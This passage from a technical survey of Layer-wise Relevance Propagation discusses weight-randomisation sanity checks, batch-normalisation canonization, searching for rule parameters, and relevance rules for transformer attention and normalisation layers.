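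The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but Guided Backprop maps hardly changed in any network. Sixt and colleagues later found that a bug in the code had kept the Guided Backprop maps identical when early layers were randomised, so the published result was partly an artefact. In the gradient × input maps, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks had random weights. The rank correlation of the absolute values remained high, but with the signs included it fell to zero almost at once. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) reports that the structure of a bird also survived the randomisation of several blocks in LRP maps for VGG-16.

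The inference from "the map barely changes" to "the method ignores the model" has five steps:

1. Randomising the weights changes what the network computes for this image.
2. When the computation changes, a faithful map must change to a similar extent.
3. The similarity score measures this change and little else.
4. If the map stays similar, it therefore does not depend on the randomised weights.
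5. A method whose maps do not depend on those weights cannot explain the model.

The last step is too strong if only the top layers have random weights. The map could still depend on the filters in the lower layers, and therefore on most of what the network has learned. But the top layers matter a great deal to a user who wants to know why the network chose one class over another. Adebayo and colleagues recommend rejecting a method only when its insensitivity conflicts with the task.

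### Composites on VGG-16 and ResNet-50

Sixt and colleagues tested two composites that used LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and either the z+ rule or α2β1 in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, randomising the weights changed the maps, but mostly at a coarse scale. Regions of the image became stronger or weaker, while the structure within each region stayed much the same.

Their cosine test, which sends two random relevance vectors down through the unchanged network, helps to explain this. The vectors did not converge in the fully connected layers but began to do so as soon as they reached the convolutional layers. Because the test treats each location separately, a cosine near 1 means that the top layers can no longer change the division of relevance among the channels at a location, but they may still change how much the location receives. If this convergence were complete, the map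 would be

R = Σ_l s_l · c_l

where c_l is a fixed pattern of pixels for location l. The top layers would determine only the numbers s_l.

For example, suppose a layer has two locations, one on a cat and one on a dog, and each passes its relevance to two pixels. The cat's location always divides its relevance 0.7 to 0.3, and the dog's always divides its relevance 0.2 to 0.8.

| Explained class | Relevance of the two locations | Relevance of the four pixels |
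|---|---|---|
| Cat | 5, −1 | 3.5, 1.5, −0.2, −0.8 |
| Dog | −1, 4 | −0.7, −0.3, 0.8, 3.2 |

The maps differ, with a cosine of −0.43, and each assigns more relevance to the right animal. But the two pixels on the cat always have relevance in the ratio 7 to 3. Such a map can show where the evidence for a class is, but not whether the network recognised the cat by its fur or its ears.

ResNet-50 is harder because its composite loses even the difference between locations. The network's only fully connected layer receives each channel's average over a 7 × 7 grid, so it has one weight per channel and class and can't weight locations separately, as the first fully connected layer in VGG-16 can. Locations in ResNet-50 can still receive different relevance because their activations differ, but mixing in the convolutional layers below soon evens out these differences.

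Three 3 × 3 convolutions in a row span the full width of ResNet-50's last grid, but only half the width of the 14 × 14 grid in the last convolutional layers of VGG-16. In the example, suppose two further layers each keep 60% of a location's relevance in place and move 40% to the other location. The cat's values of 5 and −1 become 2.6 and 1.4 after the first layer, then 2.12 and 1.88 after the second. The dog's values become 1 and 2, then 1.4 and 1.6. Both maps now divide relevance almost evenly between the animals.

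ResNet-50's skip connections carry some relevance past the mixing, but Sixt and colleagues found that the composites still converged across the whole image. They also argue that Contrastive Excitation Backprop makes the map more sensitive to the class by introducing negative relevance in the final fully connected layer, but that adding more fully connected layers below would remove this sensitivity.

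### Why a faithful map may stay similar

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), several of whom helped to introduce LRP in 2015, dispute the first three steps of the inference in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They accept that a map should respond to changes in the model, but argue that even a faithful map can change only a limited amount when randomisation starts at the top layers.

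The network can be written as f(x) = g(φ(x)), where φ is the intact lower part and g is the randomised upper part. If φ does not depend on a pixel, neither does the output, whatever g computes. A faithful map should then give that pixel no relevance before or after randomisation, which makes the two maps more alike.

They illustrate this with a composite on VGG-16 that used LRP-0 in the fully connected layers, LRP-γ in the convolutional layers and z^B at the pixels. They kept the weights up to layer 12 and randomised the rest with five seeds. Facial features, a flagstick and the outline of a fish stood out both before and after randomisation, while a lake and grass remained irrelevant. Explaining the sum of the activations at layer 12, without the upper layers, separated relevant from irrelevant areas in a similar way.

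Their second argument concerns strong activations. Suppose that every activation in one group is at least K times as large as every activation in another, and that a neuron above has random weights drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero. If the large activations contribute a positive total, the probability that the small ones contribute at least as much is no more than

1/2 − (1/π) · arctan(K / √(n_S / n_L))

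where n_S and n_L are the sizes of the two groups. For K = 10 and groups of equal size, this is about 3%. With nine times as many small activations, it is about 9%. Strongly activated regions therefore tend to dominate the output even when the weights above them are random, and under many attribution methods they also dominate the map.

The theorem covers only one neuron, so it doesn't predict how similar two complete maps should be. It also concerns the size of contributions more than their sign. Random weights are as likely to make a strong activation count against a class as for it. This fits the results for gradient × input, where the absolute values stayed similar but the signs did not. Binder and colleagues say the test is especially misleading when it uses absolute scores. For a composite that preserves negative relevance in its upper layers, a comparison that keeps the signs is much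 more informative.

Skip connections can preserve much of a network's computation when a layer is randomised. When Binder and colleagues randomised one convolutional layer near the top of ResNet-34, the logits for the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with their original values. They used LRP to separate the relevance that passed through the skip connection from the relevance that passed through the randomised weights. The relevance through the randomised weights changed greatly, but the relevance through the skip connection was larger and hardly changed, so the whole map stayed similar. This was the correct result because the output had not changed much either. The same reasoning doesn't justify similar maps after randomising the final fully connected layer, which has no skip connection around it.

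These arguments weaken the conclusions from randomised weights, but they do less to explain the convergence that Sixt and colleagues measured. Their cosine test changes no weights, so it propagates both relevance vectors through the same activations. LRP-0 uses those activations too and did not converge, so surviving activations alone cannot explain cosines close to 1.

### Noise can improve the score

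The similarity measure causes a separate problem. SSIM compares small patches of two maps, A and B, and one of its factors is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Binder and colleagues prove that, among maps whose patches have fixed means and no negative covariance, the similarity is lowest when the covariance is zero. A method that returned random noise would therefore do extremely well on the test, although its maps would contain no information about the model.

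Noise can make a method seem sensitive to the weights even when it ignores them completely. Suppose a method always returns the same map, with a variance of 1, whatever the weights are. Ignoring the small constant, the factor is 1. If the method now adds fresh noise with a variance of 3 to each map, each map has a variance of 4, the covariance is still 1, and the factor falls to 2/8, or 0.25, as if the method had become much more sensitive to the weights.

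Gradient maps are deterministic, but in a deep network the gradient varies so erratically that the maps before and after randomisation may be almost uncorrelated. In that case, low similarity does not show how much of the original map was useful.

Changing the measure does not solve the problem, because Binder and colleagues prove similar results for rank correlation and mean squared difference. They also criticise dividing each map by its largest absolute value, as Adebayo and colleagues did, because one extreme pixel then sets the scale for the comparison. Binder and colleagues instead divide by the root mean square, so two uncorrelated maps with a mean of zero have a mean squared difference of 2. The gradient and Integrated Gradients came close to this value in their experiments.

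### Randomisation and perturbation give different rankings

Weight randomisation and perturbation tests give conflicting rankings of attribution methods. Binder and colleagues compared the two on ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, using 1,000 ImageNet images. For the perturbation test, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of each image, one after another, with patches from a blurred copy. Guided Backprop and several versions of LRP did much better on this test than the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, but worse under weight randomisation.

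Binder and colleagues take this conflict as evidence against using randomisation to rank methods. Their results for noise support that conclusion, but the conflict does not show that the maps with better perturbation scores explain the class. A map that marks strongly activated regions can score well on a perturbation test whichever class it is meant to explain, and it can also change little when the top layers are randomised. Both results would be correct, because the tests measure different properties.

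Binder and colleagues recommend using weight randomisation only as a yes-or-no test of whether the weights affect the map, not to choose between two methods that both pass. They also acknowledge the problem of unnatural inputs in perturbation tests.

### Bounds that do not depend on the weights

In September 2025, Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, offered a mathematical reason for LRP's low sensitivity to weight randomisation. They start with a total relevance of 1 and apply LRP-αβ to all n layers. For the z+ rule, every score must then lie between 0 and 1. For β above zero, they bound the width of the range by

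2^(n−1) · (1 + 2β) · (1 + β)^(n−1)

The weights do not appear in this formula because LRP-αβ splits relevance in proportion to shares, which do not grow when all the weights do. The corresponding bound for the gradient is a product of the norms of the weight matrices, so large weights can produce very large gradients.

The bound explains why random weights cannot make the scores arbitrarily large, but not why the pattern of the map should survive. Under the z+ rule, the maps (1, 0) and (0, 1) both satisfy the bound, although they assign all the relevance to different inputs. The bound can also be very loose. It is about 3.2 billion for α2β1 in a 16-layer network. The rank-1 theorem better explains why the patterns are similar, because it concerns the direction of the relevance vectors.

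The result applies even less directly to composites. A composite with LRP-0 or LRP-ε at the top includes layers that the bound does not cover. For LRP-γ, the paper requires γ to be greater than 1 and large enough that, in every neuron with positive contributions,

N_j < √γ · P_j

The usual value of 0.25 is therefore outside the theorem. The experiments used values of 100 and 1,000 without checking this condition and did not include a weight-randomisation test. They measured how quickly the average of several maps settles when the image varies slightly. On ResNet-50, the typical distance between two averages was 447 to 1,796 times as large for the gradient as for the z+ rule. After Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan rescaled the averages to the same length, it was 2.1 to 3.1 times as large, so most of the original difference came from the scale of the scores.

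### Revised tests and a check for composites

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) is one of several attempts to improve the randomisation test. It controls the task as well as the weights. Yona and Greenfeld train one model to recognise a shape and another to recognise a digit in the same pictures, then compare their maps with those of a random model. The ordinary gradient and Guided Backprop both pass, because the maps highlight the object that determines the label. However, the two trained models can differ in every layer, so a pass shows that a map depends on the model, but not that it depends on the top layers.

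The result also depends on the measure. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that infidelity rose markedly once two or three layers had random weights, while max-sensitivity hardly changed. Binder and colleagues suggest leaving out both pixels to which the lower layers do not respond and relevance that passes through skip connections, but they note that such corrections must be adapted to each architecture. Hedström and others also proposed corrections in 2024, and Zheng and colleagues mention sampling to reduce the effect of noise.

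A failed randomisation test is most informative when the user randomises only the fully connected layers, confirms that the logits have changed, and keeps the signs when comparing the maps. If the maps still match, the composite does not show what those layers contributed. If the maps differ, the layers' weights have some effect on them, but that effect may be noise, a change of sign or the coarse rescaling seen on VGG-16.

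A user who wants to know whether a composite distinguishes classes can test that directly, without changing any weights:

1. Choose images that contain objects of two classes, both with clearly positive logits.
2. Compute a map for each class with the same composite, keep the signs, and divide each map by its root mean square.
3. Measure the cosine between the maps, and check whether positive relevance moves to the right object.
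4. Add slight noise to the image and recompute the map for one class. If this changes the map as much as switching the class did, the difference between the classes may be noise.
5. Compare the absolute values of the two class maps within small patches. If they match in every patch, the class affects where the relevance goes but not which details it highlights.

This check avoids the objection that a network with random weights is unlike any network in use. Computing the cosine at each layer also shows where the difference between the classes disappears. If the difference is still large just below the fully connected layers but vanishes further down, the rule to change is the one in the convolutional layers where it vanishes.

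## Preparing the network and searching for rule parameters

An LRP map depends on the rule used for each layer, on how the network's programmer divided the computation into layers, and on the values of γ, ε and α, which users often copy from earlier work. Researchers have tried to standardise the layers by rewriting the network, and to choose the values by automatic search.

### One function, two maps

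An attribution method is implementation invariant if it gives the same map for any two networks that compute the same function. Gradient × input has this property because a derivative depends only on the function, but most LRP rules lack it.

The small network for the larger of two positive inputs shows this. It had three hidden neurons, and at (3, 2) the z+ rule gave relevances of 2 and 1. Two hidden neurons can compute the same function:

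max(x_1, x_2) = max(0, x_1 − x_2) + max(0, x_2)

At (3, 2) these neurons have activations of 1 and 2. The z+ rule assigns the first neuron's relevance to input 1 and the second's to input 2, so the map is now (1, 2). Uniform LRP-0 gives (3, 0) for both networks, as gradient × input does.

Sarpong and Commey list LRP as implementation invariant under "standard rules". The example contradicts this because it uses the z+ rule, which is standard. Zennit's user guide also states that LRP is not implementation invariant.

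### Merging batch normalisation

According to the guide, the most common cause in practice is batch normalisation. After training, a batch normalisation layer uses a fixed mean μ and variance v for each neuron, so it only rescales and shifts the neuron's total z:

BN(z) = s · (z − μ) + b_BN  with s = w_BN / √(v + δ)

Training sets w_BN and b_BN, and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the layer directly follows a linear or convolutional layer, as in ResNets, one can merge the two into a single layer with new weights and a new bias:

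w′_ij = s_j · w_ij  b′_j = s_j · (b_j − μ_j) + b_BN,j

The network's output stays the same. Rewriting a network in this way is called canonization.

The example neuron with contributions of 4, −3 and 1 shows what merging changes. If s = −3, μ = 3 and b_BN = 1, the neuron's total of 2 becomes −3 · (2 − 3) + 1 = 4. The merged layer has contributions of −12, 9 and −3 and a bias of 10, which also sum to 4. The table shows how the z+ rule then splits a relevance of 4 if the inputs receive the bias's share.

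| Treatment of batch normalisation | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Separate, passes relevance on unchanged | 3.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Separate, uses the ordinary gradient | −9.6 | 0 | −2.4 |

Only the merged version identifies input 2 as the one that raised the output. Input 2 lowered the neuron's total, but the negative scale turned this into an increase. The last row shows what Zennit's EpsilonPlus composite does in a convolutional layer without canonization. The composite has no rule for batch normalisation, so Zennit multiplies the relevance by the slope s. When s is positive, the shares within a neuron stay the same, but each neuron's relevance still grows or shrinks by its own factor, which changes the balance between neurons and breaks conservation.

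Merging is harder when batch normalisation comes before a convolution that pads the image with a border of zeros, because the shift applies to the image but not to the border. In an example from Pahde and colleagues, batch normalisation adds 1 to every value of a 3 × 3 image, and a 2 × 2 filter of ones moves across it. The merged bias has to be 4 in the interior, 2 along the edges and 1 at the corners, but an ordinary convolutional layer has only one bias per filter.

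Canonization doesn't make LRP implementation-invariant in general. The two networks for the larger input contain no batch normalisation, but their maps still differ.

### DenseNets

DenseNets apply batch normalisation first, then a ReLU, then a convolution. Each block receives the outputs of many earlier blocks, so a convolutional layer feeds several batch normalisation layers with different scales and cannot be merged with all of them. Batch normalisation cannot be merged into the convolution that follows it either, because the ReLU lies between them.

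Pahde and colleagues solve this by swapping the batch normalisation and the ReLU. Batch normalisation gives zero at the threshold t = μ − b_BN / s, so it can be written as s · (x − t). The swap replaces the ReLU with a function T that stops at t instead of zero:

ReLU(BN(x)) = BN(T(x))  with T(x) = max(x, t) if s > 0, and min(x, t) if s < 0

With s = 2 and t = 3, for example, an input of 5 gives 4 in either order. An input of 1 gives 0, because T first raises it to 3. The batch normalisation is now directly before the convolution and can be merged with it. The published formula has −t instead of t in the condition for negative s, which would change the network's output. Anyone who implements the swap should check that the outputs before and after are equal up to rounding.

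The swap also affects the rules, because a neuron that the ReLU would have set to zero now outputs t. The merged bias cancels this in the forward pass, but the neuron's contribution is still nonzero, so it can receive relevance under the z+ rule. If t is negative, the layer above also gets negative inputs, which LRP-γ was not designed to handle.

### Skip connections and gates

In PyTorch models, the addition at the end of a skip connection is often a line of code rather than a layer, so a composite cannot assign a rule to it. The ordinary gradient of a sum sends the full relevance into both branches, which doubles the total. ResNet-50 has 16 such additions, so relevance could grow by a factor of 2¹⁶, or 65,536.

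Zennit's canonizer for ResNets replaces the addition of the skip connection and the block's output with an explicit layer, so that Zennit's composites can split relevance between the two in proportion to their values. If the skip connection carries 3 and the block adds 1, a relevance of 4 splits into 3 and 1. This is LRP-0 applied to a sum, so it also produces large relevances of opposite sign when the two values nearly cancel. Concatenation, which DenseNets use to combine blocks, needs no rule because the gradient already returns each value's relevance to the block it came from.

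Other architectures need their own adjustments. EfficientNets multiply some channels by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the image. Pahde and colleagues give all the relevance to the channel and none to the gate. In the Relation Network from CLEVR-XAI, the last batch normalisation merges into a fully connected layer with 180 inputs. Only 48 of these are image features, and the merge must not change the weights for the rest, which are coordinates and the encoded question.

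### What canonization did to the scores

Pahde and colleagues measured the effect of canonization on 50 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, with up to 640 images each. They tested the z+ rule throughout (Excitation Backprop) and two composites that use LRP-ε in the fully connected layers and either z+ or α2β1 in the convolutional layers. The next table gives the z+ composite's scores before and after canonization, with one measure from each of their five groups.

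| Measure | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparseness (high is better) | 0.51 → 0.62 | 0.51 → 0.58 | 0.50 → 0.73 | 0.67 → 0.66 |
| Faithfulness (high) | 0.36 → 0.39 | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.28 → 0.30 | 0.26 → 0.33 |
| Relevance inside the box (high) | 0.64 → 0.71 | 0.65 → 0.69 | 0.69 → 0.79 | 0.71 → 0.77 |
| Average sensitivity (low) | 0.19 → 0.21 | 0.14 → 0.15 | 0.12 → 0.21 | 0.63 → 0.19 |
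| Similarity to another class's map (low) | 0.57 → 0.54 | 0.70 → 0.70 | 0.61 → 0.65 | 0.39 → 0.48 |

Faithfulness here is the average fall in the class score as blurred patches replace the most relevant regions. Canonization raised the share of relevance inside the box in all four networks, but it improved faithfulness only slightly in every network except DenseNet-121. The DenseNet maps also became far more stable. Before canonization, they often concentrated on small groups of pixels, which made them sparse but unfaithful.

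On EfficientNet-B0, canonization harmed the composite with α2β1. Its faithfulness fell from 0.29 to 0.20 and its relevance inside the box from 0.79 to 0.73. Pahde and colleagues conclude that α2β1 is poorly suited to this architecture. The composite's faithfulness also fell on the larger EfficientNet-B4, and for both networks on Pascal VOC 2012, so the result is unlikely to be due to the choice of images. Canonization also reduced Excitation Backprop's localisation on EfficientNet-B0, from 0.79 to 0.72.

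Canonized networks tended to give more similar maps for different classes. Pahde and colleagues attribute this to maps that focus better on the object, which is plausible for images that contain a single object. But the pattern comes largely from DenseNet-121, where similarity rose for all three configurations. Across the other three networks, similarity rose in three cases, fell in three and stayed the same in three. The DenseNet maps had been so unstable before canonization that noise may account for much of their earlier difference between classes.

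On CLEVR-XAI, Pahde and colleagues used the arrangement of rules that Arras and colleagues had found best. The share of top-ranked pixels inside the mask rose from 0.54 to 0.63 for complex questions and stayed at 0.70 for simple ones. Faithfulness hardly changed for either.

Both these scores and the algebra support canonization. Without canonization, relevance can have the wrong sign or size for reasons unrelated to what the network computes.

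### A grid search over γ

Pahde and colleagues also searched for good values of γ in a version of VGG-13 with batch normalisation. They split the network's ten convolutional layers into three groups (1–3, 4–7 and 8–10) and treated the fully connected layers as a fourth. For each group they tried γ values of 0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 10. This gives 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations, or 2,592 when each is tried with and without canonization.

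The measures responded to different parts of the network:

- Robustness depended on γ in the lowest three layers and not on the other groups.
- The similarity between maps for different classes depended mostly on γ in the fully connected layers.
- For faithfulness, the best γ in the lowest layers changed considerably with canonization.

A high γ in the lowest layers appeared to help on every measure, because it removed noise. These results support the usual order of rules in a composite.

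However, a different combination scored best on each measure, so the search produced no single recommended setting. The best combinations for faithfulness, localisation and complexity also gave visibly different heatmaps. Pahde and colleagues show the best values in graphs and heatmaps but do not list them in a table.

Each curve in the graphs holds γ fixed in one group and averages over all the settings of the other three, including many that nobody would choose, such as γ = 10 in the fully connected layers with γ = 0 below. A value that does well on average may therefore not be part of the best combination.

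### EVO-LRP

A grid search that tunes every layer separately quickly becomes too large. Six values for each of VGG-16's sixteen layers would give about 2.8 trillion combinations. *EVO-LRP* (Zhang, Santacruz and colleagues, 2025) replaced the grid with an evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy).

CMA-ES draws a set of candidate settings from a normal distribution with one dimension per parameter. It scores the candidates, moves the centre of the distribution towards the best ones, and stretches the distribution in the directions that led to improvement. It then draws the next set. The algorithm uses only the scores, so it works with measures such as pixel removal that have no usable gradient.

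Zhang and colleagues used one rule throughout VGG-16 but let its parameter vary by layer. They tuned either α, with β = α − 1, or ε, with values up to 1. Each search ran for up to 300 rounds of 100 candidates and scored them on 64 ImageNet images. They optimized faithfulness correlation, sparseness and average sensitivity, first separately and then in pairs.

| Method | Faithfulness (high is better) | Sparseness (high) | Average sensitivity (low) |
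|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned LRP-αβ | 1.46 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Tuned LRP-ε | 0.06 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Uniform LRP-0 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 1.16 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| LIME | 2.24 | 0.48 | 0.62 |

LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the image. Its faithfulness score varied widely between images.

These numbers are hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues define faithfulness as the absolute value of a correlation, which cannot exceed 1, but report values of 1.46 and 2.24. They define sparseness as the sum of the absolute scores divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. That ratio is never below 1 and is higher for diffuse maps than for sparse ones, yet every reported value is below 1. The code must therefore have computed something other than the printed formulas.

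The experiment did not include any standard composites, so it does not show a gain over them. The only untuned version of LRP was uniform LRP-0, a weak baseline for a deep network. Even an untuned z+ composite might have beaten uniform LRP-0 on all three measures.

Zhang and colleagues searched over the type of rule as well as its parameters, but this did not consistently beat a single rule with tuned parameters. They attribute this to the size of the search, which is probably right, because the larger search includes every single-rule setting and so its best possible result on the tuning images cannot be worse. The finding is therefore evidence that the search is difficult, but provides little evidence about composites.

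The maps that distinguish a French loaf from a wine bottle need similar caution, because Zhang and colleagues subtracted the average map for all classes from each one before displaying it, much as contrastive LRP does. The difference between the two maps therefore comes partly from the subtraction, and the tuned rule alone may give similar maps for both classes.

They do not state whether they removed the 64 tuning images from the evaluation. If the evaluation covered all 50,000 validation images, including them would matter little, since they are 0.13% of the total. The lack of a second network is a larger gap. The search also seems not to have always worked. Tuned LRP-ε scored lower on faithfulness than LRP-0, although a tiny ε reproduces LRP-0 almost exactly. Either the tuned values suited the 64 images better than the rest, or the two implementations differ in some other way.

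### Fitting the measure instead of the model

Tuning can go wrong in two ways, and separate test images guard against only one of them. The first is overfitting, in which a setting scores well on the tuning images by luck. If 1,296 settings were equally good and their scores differed only by independent noise, the best would still appear about 3.3 standard errors above average. Real settings have correlated scores because they are tested on the same images, so the effect is smaller, but the best setting's score on the tuning images is still too high.

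A search for rule parameters can also overfit the measure used to score the attributions. If a localisation score rewards relevance on the object, tuning will push relevance onto the object even when the network used the background. The score has the same bias on new images, so the improvement also appears on held-out data.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) generalises LRP-αβ with several new parameters, including a temperature that controls how strongly relevance concentrates on each neuron's dominant inputs. The search covered 2,021 configurations across all the compared methods, using 50 tuning images, one per class. The selected configurations were then run once on 565 test images. The next table shows vision transformer results for plain α2β1 and the version tuned for localisation.

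| Setting | Relevance inside the object (high is better) | Pixel flipping, first 20% (low) | Max-sensitivity (low) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain α2β1 | 0.509 | 6.97 | 0.166 |
| Tuned for localisation | 0.711 | 7.48 | 0.729 |

The gain in localisation held on the test images, and the same parameters also beat every competing method on Pascal VOC 2012, even though only the competitors were retuned for that dataset. But the tuned maps were less faithful, as measured by pixel flipping, and much less stable. Tuning the parameters for faithfulness instead improved the pixel-flipping score to 6.78 (lower is better). *Playing the Network Backward* warns that sharper maps can remove evidence the network relied on outside the object.

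Tuning on a faithfulness measure carries a similar risk, because the chosen setting may exploit how the network reacts to grey or blurred patches. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026), for instance, evaluated the faithfulness of several explanation methods and used the same evaluation to select LRP rules for each of its three models. This is a reasonable way to choose rules, but the winning score is then not independent evidence that the rules are faithful.

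A sound protocol would therefore hold out an evaluation measure as well as images. Someone who tunes by pixel flipping could test the result with a different way of replacing the removed pixels, and then with a different type of measure, such as whether relevance moves to the right object when the target class changes. The tuning measure should match the purpose of the map, and the final test should run only once. The comparison needs to include standard composites, with their parameters tuned over the same number of trials.

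Whether to hold out a network from the parameter search depends on how general the claim is. A user who wants to explain one particular model can tune the rules to that model. Someone who recommends a setting for VGG-16 in general should at least test it on a copy trained from a different random initialization, and a claim about convolutional networks needs tests on other architectures.

### What to report

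*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* states that the choice of rule for each layer is a design decision that authors should justify. Readers also need enough detail to repeat it. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for attribution studies in general, which includes the explained output, the way features are grouped, any rescaling for display, random seeds, and the results of sanity checks. An LRP map needs further details:

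- the rule and parameter values for every layer, by layer name, including pooling layers and additions
- whether ε is an absolute number or a fraction of the layer's typical total, and which sign convention β follows
- how the rules treat biases, and the pixel bounds if the composite uses z^B
- which layers were merged or swapped, and how closely the outputs matched afterwards
- whether the backward pass started from the logit, a probability or 1
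- how the scores of the colour channels were combined
- the software version
- for tuned parameters, the measure, the images, the range of values and the number of settings tried.

Layer names matter because descriptions by group can be ambiguous. Pahde and colleagues describe their groups in two ways, one of which includes a thirteenth convolutional layer that VGG-13 does not have. Publishing the composite as code avoids this ambiguity. The model's weights should be saved before canonization, because Zennit changes them while a canonizer is active and a copy made then would contain the merged layers.

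## Rule choice in transformers

A transformer is a stack of blocks that all contain the same operations, so a composite that assigns rules by layer type gives every block the same set of rules. In VGG-16, such a composite also varies the rules by depth, because the convolutional layers come first and the fully connected layers last. The main choice in a transformer is how to treat each operation inside a block. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes LRP for transformers as one backward pass with altered derivatives at the nonlinearities, attention layers and normalisation layers.

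### What a block computes

A transformer takes a sequence of tokens, such as pieces of words or patches of an image, and represents each token as a vector. Each block updates these vectors in two steps. Attention moves information between tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. A skip connection adds each step's output to its input.

An attention head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. The score s_ji measures how well the query of token j matches the key of token i. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights A_ji, and the output for token j is a weighted sum of the values:

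s_ji = q_j · k_i / √d  A_ji = exp(s_ji) / Σ_i′ exp(s_ji′)  o_j = Σ_i A_ji · v_i

Here d is the length of the key. With fixed attention weights, the last formula would be an ordinary linear layer. But the weights also depend on the tokens, so the head multiplies two quantities that both come from the input.

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a set of values and divides by their standard deviation:

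y_i = (x_i − mean) / √(var + δ)

Layer normalisation computes its mean and variance from the current input, so canonization can't merge it into a neighbouring layer the way it merges batch normalisation.

The MLP usually contains a GELU or SiLU, smooth variants of the ReLU that multiply their input by a number between 0 and 1. In some models, such as Gemma2, the MLP also multiplies the result by a second vector computed from the same token. This operation is called a gated product.

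Activations in a transformer can be negative almost anywhere, whereas LRP-γ and the z+ rule in their usual forms need non-negative activations. Many transformer composites use LRP-0 or LRP-ε in every linear layer. The noise that these rules cause in deep convolutional networks may be milder in transformers, which have skip connections. Balduzzi and colleagues found that gradients keep more of their structure in networks with skip connections, although the networks they studied had no attention layers.

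### Where conservation fails

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, looked for the operations that break conservation. They wrote gradient × input as a propagation rule for any operation with inputs x_i and outputs y_j,

R(x_i) = Σ_j (∂y_j/∂x_i) · (x_i / y_j) · R(y_j)

and compared the total relevance before and after each operation. Layer normalisation loses nearly all of it:

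Σ_i R(x_i) = (1 − var / (var + δ)) · Σ_i R(y_i)

With a variance of 1 and δ = 0.00001, about one part in 100,000 of the relevance remains. The sum of gradient × input measures how the output changes when all the inputs grow in proportion, and layer normalisation cancels such growth. For example, inputs of 3 and 1 become 1 and −1, as do inputs of 6 and 2.

An attention head can lose or add relevance. Ali and colleagues show that, if the scores and the token vectors both average zero under the attention weights, the total changes by

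2 · Σ_j Cov_j(s_j, x) · ∂f/∂o_j

where Cov_j is the covariance between the scores and the token vectors under token j's attention weights. The scores are computed from those same vectors, so the covariance is unlikely to be zero. Some heads then receive too much relevance and others too little.

The MLP causes two more problems. The ordinary gradient of a GELU multiplies relevance by 1.29 at an input of 1 and by −0.53 at an input of −1, reversing its sign. Gradient × input also doubles relevance at a gated product. If the explained output is 3 × 4 = 12, each factor receives 12, for a total of 24.

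### A rule for each operation

The usual remedy is to treat part of an operation as a fixed number during the backward pass, so that the rest is linear. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, collect the resulting rules:

| Operation | What the rule holds fixed | How relevance moves |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | nothing | LRP-0, LRP-ε or LRP-γ |
| Layer normalisation | the divisor | LN-rule, below |
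| GELU or SiLU | the factor between 0 and 1 | identity rule: R(x) = R(y) |
| Gated product y = a · b | half of the product | half rule: R(a) = R(b) = R(y)/2 |
| Attention | the attention weights | constant-attention rule, below |

With a fixed divisor, layer normalisation only subtracts a mean, which is a linear operation. If it averages N values, the LN-rule of Ali and colleagues is

R(x_i) = Σ_j (x_i c_ij / Σ_i′ x_i′ c_i′j) · R(y_j)

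where c_ij is 1 − 1/N if i = j and −1/N otherwise. In the example with inputs of 3 and 1, the first output is 0.5 · 3 − 0.5 · 1 = 1. If its relevance is also 1, the inputs receive 1.5 and −0.5.

The constant-attention rule, which papers call the AH-rule or CP-LRP, applies LRP-0 to the weighted sum of values. For component p of the vectors, it is

R(v_ip) = Σ_j (A_ji v_ip / o_jp) · R(o_jp)

Queries and keys receive no relevance, so a token that determines where a head attends gets none for doing so, although it can still receive relevance through its own value.

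All of these rules can be implemented without a separate backward program. Ali and colleagues mark the fixed quantities in the code so that no gradient flows through them, then compute ordinary gradient × input. This takes no longer than gradient × input on the unmodified network, and usually takes less time.

Two implementations of the constant-attention rule can differ elsewhere in the block. Ali and colleagues changed only attention and layer normalisation and used the ordinary gradient for everything else. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* points out that early implementations therefore had no LRP rule for the activation functions in the MLP. A poor result from such an implementation may come from how it handles the MLP rather than from the attention rule.

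### AttnLRP and a two-token example

Achtibat and others introduced AttnLRP in 2024 because they considered it unfaithful to ignore how the attention weights arise. AttnLRP splits the relevance of each product equally between the attention weights and the values:

R(v_ip) = Σ_j A_ji v_ip / (2 o_jp) · R(o_jp)
R(A_ji) = Σ_p A_ji v_ip / (2 o_jp) · R(o_jp)

It then passes the weights' half back through the softmax:

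R(s_ji) = s_ji · (R(A_ji) − A_ji · Σ_i′ R(A_ji′))

Each score is itself a product of a query and a key, so AttnLRP splits its relevance in half again:

R(q_jr) = Σ_i (q_jr k_ir / √d) / (2 s_ji) · R(s_ji)
R(k_ir) = Σ_j (q_jr k_ir / √d) / (2 s_ji) · R(s_ji)

In practice, each denominator also contains a small stabilising constant. The softmax formula comes from a first-order Taylor expansion at the actual scores and is the same as applying gradient × input to the softmax alone.

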